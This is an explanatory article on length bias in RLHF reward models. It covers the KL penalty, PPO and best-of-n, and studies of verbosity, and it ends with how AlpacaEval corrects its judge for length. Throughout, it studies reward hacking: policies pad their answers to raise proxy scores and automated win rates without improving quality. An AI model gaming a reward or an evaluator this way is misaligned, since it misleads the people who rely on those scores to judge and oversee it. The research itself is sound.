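# Length bias in learned reward models and how KL penalties limit reward hacking

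## Reward models, policy training and the KL penalty

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate answers people have written, and then from people's judgments of its own answers. The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to reproduce their choices by giving each response a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

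The reward model's score is a proxy reward that stands in for true quality, which is whatever the annotators were meant to judge. Where the two differ, training can raise the score without improving the answers. Reward models often score long responses too highly, an error that researchers call length bias. The usual safeguard against this and other errors is the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the language model moves away from the version that training began with.

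The policy, π, is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model used for comparison. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has so far only learned to imitate written answers, and the policy starts as a copy of it.

### From comparisons to a score

An early large-scale case is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Hired labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. Comparing is easier than grading, and Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a person who could not say whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 can often say which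 of two is more accurate.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

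Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance.

Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

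averaged over the dataset. If the reward model puts the winner one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the winner one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and pushes hardest where the model has the order wrong. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model out of the supervised model itself, with one new layer on top that outputs a number.

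This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. For example, scores of 2 and 1 fit a label as well as scores of 102 and 101, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 3 on another. Researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted them so that the untrained policy's responses averaged 0.

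The labels are also noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats all of this disagreement as random.

More important for length bias, a label doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. An annotator may pick a longer answer because it contains a caveat that the shorter one omits, but the reward model can fit that label by rewarding either the caveat or the extra words. Zhao describes the second outcome as a route to verbosity, because length alone becomes a useful predictor of preference if short answers in the data often lack something important.

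### Two ways to raise the score

With a finished reward model in hand, developers can change the policy or simply select among its outputs.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts the score to expect. The advantage, Â, is roughly the amount by which the result beats that expectation. PPO makes choices with a positive advantage more probable and choices with a negative advantage less probable, by maximizing the average of

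min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â ),

where ρ is the new probability of a choice divided by its probability before the update. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a good choice has become 20 percent more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm, drops the value function and computes the advantage by comparing each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

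The clip slows changes to the policy but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move from where it started. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's built-in restraint keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than the initial one. Small changes can therefore accumulate. For example, fifty successive increases of 20 percent multiply a small probability about 9,000-fold.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so doubling every score doesn't change which response is kept. A fresh response from the reference policy has one chance in n + 1 of outscoring the best of n others, ignoring ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove the matching bound in *Theoretical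 Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They show that best-of-n beats the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time when judged by the reward model's own scores, which is 94 percent for n = 16.

### KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the policy's average log-probability ratio to the reference policy, over the policy's own responses:

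KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each of them half the time, and after training the policy gives the first 90 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. A policy that always gave the first response would reach log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum in this example. The divergence is larger when the policy moves toward responses that were rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy had given the first response only 1 percent of the time, raising it to 50 percent would produce a divergence of 1.61 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the 90 percent example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

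For best-of-n a short calculation replaces the measurement. For any response, let u be the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. For an ordinary sample, u falls evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1), so the log ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy is log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the winning sample log u averages −1/n, which gives

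KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence from best-of-n sampling is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, the largest n Gao and colleagues used to test their predictions, it is about 10, so sampling sixty times as much as at n = 1,000 adds only about four nats.

Papers, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, long quoted this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound. The calculation assumes that the n samples are all different, which fails when the model has few possible responses. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one with a higher score. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. For longer text the error is usually negligible. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at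 most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. Most responses of a paragraph or more have a probability below one in a billion, and with δ at that value and n = 1,000, the overshoot is at most 0.002 nats.

Different methods can make different amounts of progress at the same KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers judged a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy with the same average reward to be about equally good, but the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the supervised model.

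### The penalized objective

If training maximizes the score and nothing else, the best possible policy gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even with a flawless reward model, since the objective doesn't reward variety. A flawed reward model makes this worse, because the top score may result from one of the model's largest errors.

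The KL penalty changes what training maximizes:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β is a price in points of reward per nat. In practice the penalty enters response by response. Each sampled response earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

and the average of R over the policy's responses is exactly J. Say β is 0.1 and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference policy to give some response. The deduction is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3 points. A response that the policy gives less often than the reference policy does earns a small bonus instead.

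Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on. The second purpose bears on reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving true quality. However, a fixed β penalizes drift without capping it, so a large enough error in the score can outweigh the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which applied the same method earlier, either holds β constant or adjusts it during training so that the divergence settles at a chosen value.

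### The policy that maximizes it

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, multiply the reference probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To see that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Putting this into J yields

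J(π) = E[ β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z − β·log(π/π_ref) ] = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way, and Zhao derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. The arbitrary constant c(x) in the scores does not change π*, since it multiplies every numerator and Z by the same factor.

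The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted toward high-scoring responses. Each extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against any other response by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The policy stays close to the reference when β is very large, and concentrates on the top-scoring response as β approaches zero. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its score, although a language model rarely assigns exactly zero to anything. Computing Z requires a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible, so PPO and related methods only approximate π*.

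Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior after updating on the reward model's scores as evidence. β sets the weight of that evidence, so a strong penalty means a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes. The Bayesian view separates two ways training can go wrong, a badly chosen target distribution and a poor approximation to it. Length bias is a problem of the first kind, because even a perfect update on biased evidence gives a biased posterior. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account is preliminary. It did not explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and it gave little guidance on settings such as β.

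### A short answer and a padded one

Suppose someone asks why ice floats, and the reference policy has three possible answers. The first correctly explains in two sentences that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid around it. The second contains the same two sentences within a page of restatement. The third is wrong. A careful reader would score them 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model, trained on data in which longer answers tended to be preferred, scores them 1, 2 and 0.

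| Answer | True quality | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two sentences | 1 | 1 | 60% | 61% | 10% |
| Correct, padded | 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 30% | 11% | 0.1% |

At β = 1, the numerators are 0.6 × e = 1.63 for the short answer, 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for the padded one and 0.3 for the wrong one. Dividing each by their sum, 2.67, gives the percentages. At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so the numerators become 32.8, 298.1 and 0.3, and the padded answer gets about 90% of the probability.

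The padded answer's extra point is length bias, a preference for the longer response beyond what its true quality warrants. At β = 1, where the policy has moved 0.18 nats, the bias does limited damage. Average proxy reward rises from 0.80 to 1.16, and average true quality also rises, from 0.65 to 0.75, because the wrong answer loses most of its share. At β = 0.25, the policy has moved 1.79 nats. Average proxy reward is now 1.90, but average true quality is 0.55, lower than before training. The shift from the short answer to the padded one is reward hacking. Some of it already occurs at β = 1, but the decline in wrong answers outweighs its effect on average true quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, and in this example it begins once β drops below about 0.9. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with trained language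 models.

Best-of-n sampling also favors the padded answer, even though it involves no training. With n = 16, it returns the padded answer 81 percent of the time, which is the probability that this answer appears at least once in sixteen draws. The KL divergence is 1.49 nats, below the 1.84 that the formula gives, because sixteen samples from three possible answers must include repeats.

The numbers for the ice question are invented, but *ODIN* (2024), a paper on removing length from the reward, calls verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice. Stiennon and colleagues had found the underlying bias toward length in 2020. They asked labelers to edit summaries to improve them, then looked at the edits that made a summary shorter. Other people preferred the edited version about three quarters of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher less than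 two thirds of the time.

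## Three datasets on which training mostly made answers longer

By 2023, most studies that used RLHF to make language models more helpful reported that answers grew longer. That could be harmless, because longer answers can hold more information and people may have good reason to prefer them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from training came from length. They trained Meta's Llama-7B on three public datasets. On two of them, length accounted for most of the rise in proxy reward.

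### The datasets and the training runs

The preference labels in the three datasets come from different sources. WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons in which human annotators chose between two long-form answers to a question. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 of these pairs. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that no human judged. A language model wrote both replies in each pair and was prompted to make one worse, for example with an instruction to be unhelpful. Replies in RLCD average 45 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 169 in WebGPT and 236 in Stack.

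For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient β of 0.04. They compared policies on 500 held-out prompts, using a panel of 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about two points, so small differences are weak evidence. Simulated annotators may also favor long answers, which would inflate the win rate of any policy that had learned to write more.

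The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD and from 203 to 257 on Stack. Answers on Stack had little room to grow because generation stopped at about 256 tokens.

Some of the added text was useful. On a WebGPT question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then wrote a paragraph about the other options. On a question about why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model wrote one sentence and the trained policy wrote seven, the last of which concluded that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

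### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length on reward from other effects by sorting the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the average reward rose within each bucket. They then averaged these rises, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket. This average, the non-length reward gain, is roughly how much training would have raised the reward if lengths had stayed the same.

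Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 20 to 80 percent. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the non-length gain is zero.

| Ordinary PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, before and after | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
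| Share not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. In a plot of reward against length, an answer 40 tokens longer often gained more reward than PPO had added at a fixed length. Stack is the exception, partly because answer length was capped and partly, the researchers believe, because technical answers need qualities other than length.

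The measure can overstate the bias. If a policy learns to add a useful caveat, and the caveat moves the answer up two length buckets, the improvement counts as a gain from length. The 2 percent figure for WebGPT therefore means that almost all of the gain in reward came from changes that also made answers longer. The reward alone is not enough to tell whether the added text was useful.

### Rewarding length alone

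A more direct test is to remove the reward model. Singhal and colleagues reran PPO with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

r(y) = 1 − | len(y)/N − 1 |.

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly N tokens and decreases as the answer gets shorter or longer. They set N to 156 on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 120 on RLCD, and kept the KL penalty. They also tried the same reward without the penalty (β = 0), and a method with no training, which samples eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest.

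| Win rate over the starting model (average length) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Policies trained with a reward based only on length did about as well against the starting model as policies trained with a reward model learned from thousands of comparisons. The differences in the first two rows are within sampling error. When the judges compared the two policies directly, the length-only policy won 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack it won only 43 percent, so the other policy there had learned something from the reward model besides length, which fits the larger non-length gain on that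 dataset.

Removing the KL penalty made answers longer on WebGPT and RLCD but lowered their win rate with the judges. The rate fell from 56 to 53 percent on WebGPT and from 64 to 51 percent on RLCD, where the policy ended up about as good as the model it started from. On Stack the change was negligible. The RLCD result is evidence that the penalty can protect quality even when the reward doesn't measure it.

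Singhal and colleagues offer two possible reasons why training for length improves answers. The judges, like people, may prefer longer answers, or PPO may improve the writing as a side effect of optimizing for length. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because, on WebGPT and RLCD, keeping the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only policy but a lower win rate. They suggest that something about the learning dynamics of RLHF is itself beneficial. This is a hypothesis, since none of their experiments isolates the mechanism.

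With a length reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted toward answers of about N tokens. Keeping the longest of eight samples also reweights the reference policy toward long answers, so the two methods should give similar results. Their results differ, perhaps partly because the length reward stops rising at N tokens, whereas selecting the longest sample also picks out answers that ramble.

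### A stronger KL penalty and other restraints

If the trouble is that training drifts toward long answers, a natural response is to restrict the drift. Singhal and colleagues tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12, the largest value at which training still converged. They also tried three other restraints:

- **Reward scaling** subtracts a running average from each score and divides by the running standard deviation.
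- **Omission** discards answers more than 24 tokens above roughly the starting average and replaces them with others from the same batch.
- **A length penalty** adds a term to the reward that falls as the answer gets longer.

| Average length (win rate against ordinary PPO) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary PPO, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
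| PPO, β = 0.12 | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Omission | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |

On WebGPT, the stronger KL penalty removed most of the added length. It also cut the average proxy reward from 0.25 to −0.06 (the starting model scored −0.45), and the judges preferred ordinary PPO 55 percent of the time. On RLCD, the stronger penalty didn't shorten answers at all, although reward and preference both fell.

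These results make sense because the penalty applies to every kind of departure from the reference policy, not just added length. On RLCD, the total reward gain fell from 0.94 to 0.61, and the non-length gain fell proportionally more, from 0.25 to 0.12. On WebGPT, the share of the gain not due to length rose from 2 to 15 percent, mainly because the total gain shrank; the non-length gain rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. These shares are rough because the paper's tables are inconsistent about the size of some gains. For the stronger penalty on WebGPT, one table gives a gain of 0.20, while the scores in another imply 0.39.

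Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by that constant, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Dividing scores by their standard deviation therefore also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty.

In every run that converged, answers were still longer than the starting model's and proxy reward was lower than under ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues conclude that length is hard to separate from the reward once the reward model is fixed. On WebGPT, however, reward scaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges had no clear preference between the two policies. The extra hundred tokens had raised the proxy reward without improving the answers in any way the judges could detect. At about the same length, reward scaling and omission also did slightly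 better with the judges than the stronger KL penalty, though the gaps are small enough to be noise.

### Where the bias comes from

The preference data only moderately favor longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the label 55.7 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. The reward models favor length much more strongly. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, computed the correlation between length and score, and averaged over prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean that score rises exactly linearly with length.

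Of the three datasets, WebGPT's labels favor longer answers the least, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. This can happen because correlation measures how consistently score follows length, not how large the effect is. A reward model that learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7 percent of the time would score the longer answer higher by log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. That lead is small, but if nothing else affected the score, length would explain all of its variation. The correlation therefore depends on how much the reward model learns besides length. The WebGPT reward model predicted held-out labels with 61.5 percent accuracy, only about six points better than picking the longer answer. The reward models for Stack and RLCD reached 70 and 80 percent.

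To see what the reward models were learning, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data. After each pass but the first, they recorded the model's confidence on each comparison, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. For most comparisons the average confidence stayed near zero, so the model made almost no progress on them. It learned mostly from a minority of "easy" examples, on which it became confident and correct.

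They then grouped the comparisons by average confidence and checked how often annotators had preferred the longer answer in each group. Annotators nearly always preferred the longer answer in the easy examples, but mostly preferred the shorter one in comparisons that the models got confidently wrong. The models' confident mistakes therefore mostly favored long answers, whereas a model that had learned about content would make some in favor of short ones. This is strong evidence that length was one of the main things the models had learned.

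Using a larger reward model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, raised accuracy only slightly. The bias also appears without a separate reward model or PPO. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

However, whether training lengthens answers depends on its goal. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and PPO with that model didn't lengthen answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless. The outputs eventually became strange in other ways, so the harmlessness model had its own exploitable errors.

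### Balancing the data

If reward models learn to prefer longer answers from unbalanced data, one remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, then discarded some until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one in each group.

| Reward model accuracy (correlation with length) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
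| Original data | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced data | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Middle half by confidence | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |
| Added mismatched answers | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Balancing worked on Stack. It nearly eliminated the correlation with length while keeping accuracy well above chance. PPO with the new reward model produced shorter answers than the starting model did, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues think this was possible because Stack contains other features that are easy to learn. On WebGPT, removing the length signal left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and they didn't train a policy with it.

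The RLCD results are more puzzling. The balanced reward model was still 73 percent accurate, so it had clearly learned something besides length, yet its correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. PPO with this model still lengthened answers, to 82 tokens, and won only 44 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. A likely explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that replies written to be helpful differ from unhelpful ones in ways that tend to accompany length, such as a readiness to elaborate. Balancing removes the direct advantage of being longer but leaves those features in place. In a related test on RLCD, the researchers dropped the low-confidence comparisons in the middle and retrained. The same pattern of learning reappeared, which suggests that the remaining data were enough to reproduce the length correlation.

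The other two data interventions had mixed results. Keeping only the middle half of the comparisons by confidence removes the easy examples, but it lowered accuracy on every dataset and gave no clear gain in preference. Adding mismatched answers trains the reward model to favor relevance, by pairing a prompt's rejected answer with a good answer to some other prompt and labeling the relevant one as preferred. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without hurting accuracy, and on Stack the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 58 percent of the time. But that policy's answers averaged 256 tokens, almost exactly as long as before. On RLCD, answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under ordinary PPO, even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen to 0.43.

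Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar mismatch on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They trained reward models from three starting models, and the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.26 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. PPO then lengthened answers by 2, 7 and 34 percent respectively, so answers grew most where the correlation was weakest. It is hard to tell why, because the starting policies also differed. The correlations may be modest partly because the data mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and Singhal and colleagues found a negative correlation for harmlessness alone.

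Shen and colleagues also tested Reddit summarization without a KL penalty. The average length was 51 with β = 0.05 and 220 with β = 0, although summaries should be short. GPT-4 preferred the penalized policy's summaries 58 percent of the time. Together with the RLCD run that rewarded length alone, this suggests that having some penalty is important, while the WebGPT and RLCD results at β = 0.12 show that strengthening an existing one can do more harm than good.

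### Length and score in newer reward models

The bias persists in current reward models, but it is weaker and no longer always favors long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from tests of five open reward models. Four are recent and rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models rank answers. The fifth is an older reward model, based on the smaller language model DeBERTa and trained without any measures to counter length bias.

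All five models gave higher scores to longer answers across RewardBench 2 as a whole. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers than others, while scores on different prompts aren't comparable. The correlation can therefore be positive even if a model never favors the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues designed a cleaner test using grade-school math problems. For each problem they generated a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The padded answers averaged 477 words, against 171 for the concise ones. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

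| Reward model | Pooled rank correlation with length | Prefers concise correct answer | Prefers padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at equal length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded. Padding made the four newer models less likely to choose the right answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 81 percent of the time when the correct answer was concise and only 56 percent when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. It is reasonable for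 a model to mark down a correct answer for padding, but not to rank it below a wrong one. The test covers only math, where correctness is easy to check, and the balance between length and quality may differ in open-ended writing.

For more general prompts, the researchers generated 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt was 0.10. This is the closest current equivalent to the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, although the prompts, policies and exact calculation differ. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a stronger association. Across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, the overall correlation was 0.31, and the highest-scoring answer was also the longest 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.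 The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the scores, which is fair, but the scores still lean toward longer answers.

The effect of a weak correlation depends on how hard developers optimize against the reward model. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt, the best of 64 answers has a score about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Its length is about 0.25 standard deviations above average with a correlation of 0.10, and about 1.7 standard deviations above with the 0.72 measured on WebGPT. By this estimate, best-of-n sampling with a current reward model should lengthen answers only slightly. PPO is harder to predict because it can move the policy toward answers that the reference policy would almost never produce, and a correlation measured on the reference policy's samples may not hold for those answers.

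## How AlpacaEval corrected its automated judge for length

To check whether training has improved a model, researchers often have another language model compare its answers with those of a third model. If the judge also favors longer answers, a policy that has learned to pad its answers will look better than it is. This may have inflated the results of the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained with length as the only reward.

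AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark for chat models. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much its scores depended on response length and then corrected for it.

### From verdicts to a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its designers chose to represent what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50 percent against itself.

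The random order prevents the judge from consistently favoring one model because of its position. The designers did not control for length, because human annotators had shown a similar bias in the data they analyzed. This omission became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, which gave developers a reason to optimize for it. Dubois and colleagues write that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

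### The same model at three lengths

To see how much length alone could change the score, Dubois and colleagues tested several models with the standard prompt, a prompt to answer "with as much detail as possible", and a prompt to be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information.

| Raw win rate (length-controlled win rate) | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
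| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% (41.9%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 64.3% (51.6%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% (23.0%) | 18.3% (23.7%) | 24.6% (23.2%) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% (21.6%) | 15.8% (30.2%) | 23.2% (33.8%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% (18.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% (15.8%) | 9.2% (19.3%) | 12.8% (22.0%) |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% (4.5%) | 2.6% (5.9%) | 2.9% (6.8%) |

A one-sentence change to the prompt shifted GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were practically tied with the standard prompt, but asking Claude for more detail put it almost nine points ahead.

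Some of the 41 points may reflect real differences in content as well as the judge's bias toward length, because asking for detail can add useful information and asking for brevity can remove it.

A judge this sensitive to length can also mislead developers about the KL penalty. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues' judges somewhat preferred ordinary PPO to PPO with a stronger penalty, but ordinary PPO also wrote much longer answers. If those judges favored length even modestly, the stronger penalty may have reduced true quality only slightly or not at all. A developer who chose β by win rate would then set it too low.

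### Removing the length term

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, because cutting or extending an answer also changes its content, so Dubois and colleagues estimate it from the judge's existing verdicts in two steps.

First, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt x:

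P(judge prefers the model) = σ( θ + φ·tanh(d/s) + ψ·γₓ ),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The three terms represent the model, the length difference and the prompt:

- θ is how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ is the strength of the link between length and the judge's preference for this particular model. The tanh function gives extra length diminishing returns. It equals 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and never exceeds 1.
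- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ is how much the tested model's results depend on it. For example, the baseline may be unusually good at coding, which makes it harder to beat on coding prompts.

AlpacaEval estimates the difficulties γₓ once, from all the models together, and then fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves existing scores unchanged.

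The second step sets the length term to zero, which is its value when the two answers are equally long. The length-controlled win rate is then the average of σ(θ + ψ·γₓ) over all prompts. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50 percent, and if one model scores 60 percent against another, the second scores 40 percent against the first.

Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, and the fitted coefficients for a long-winded model are θ = −0.5 and φ = 1. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first prompt and two standard deviations longer on the second.

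| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Prompt term | +0.40 | −0.40 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 | |
| Predicted preference, all terms | 66.0% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| Predicted preference, length term at zero | 47.5% | 28.9% | 38.2% |

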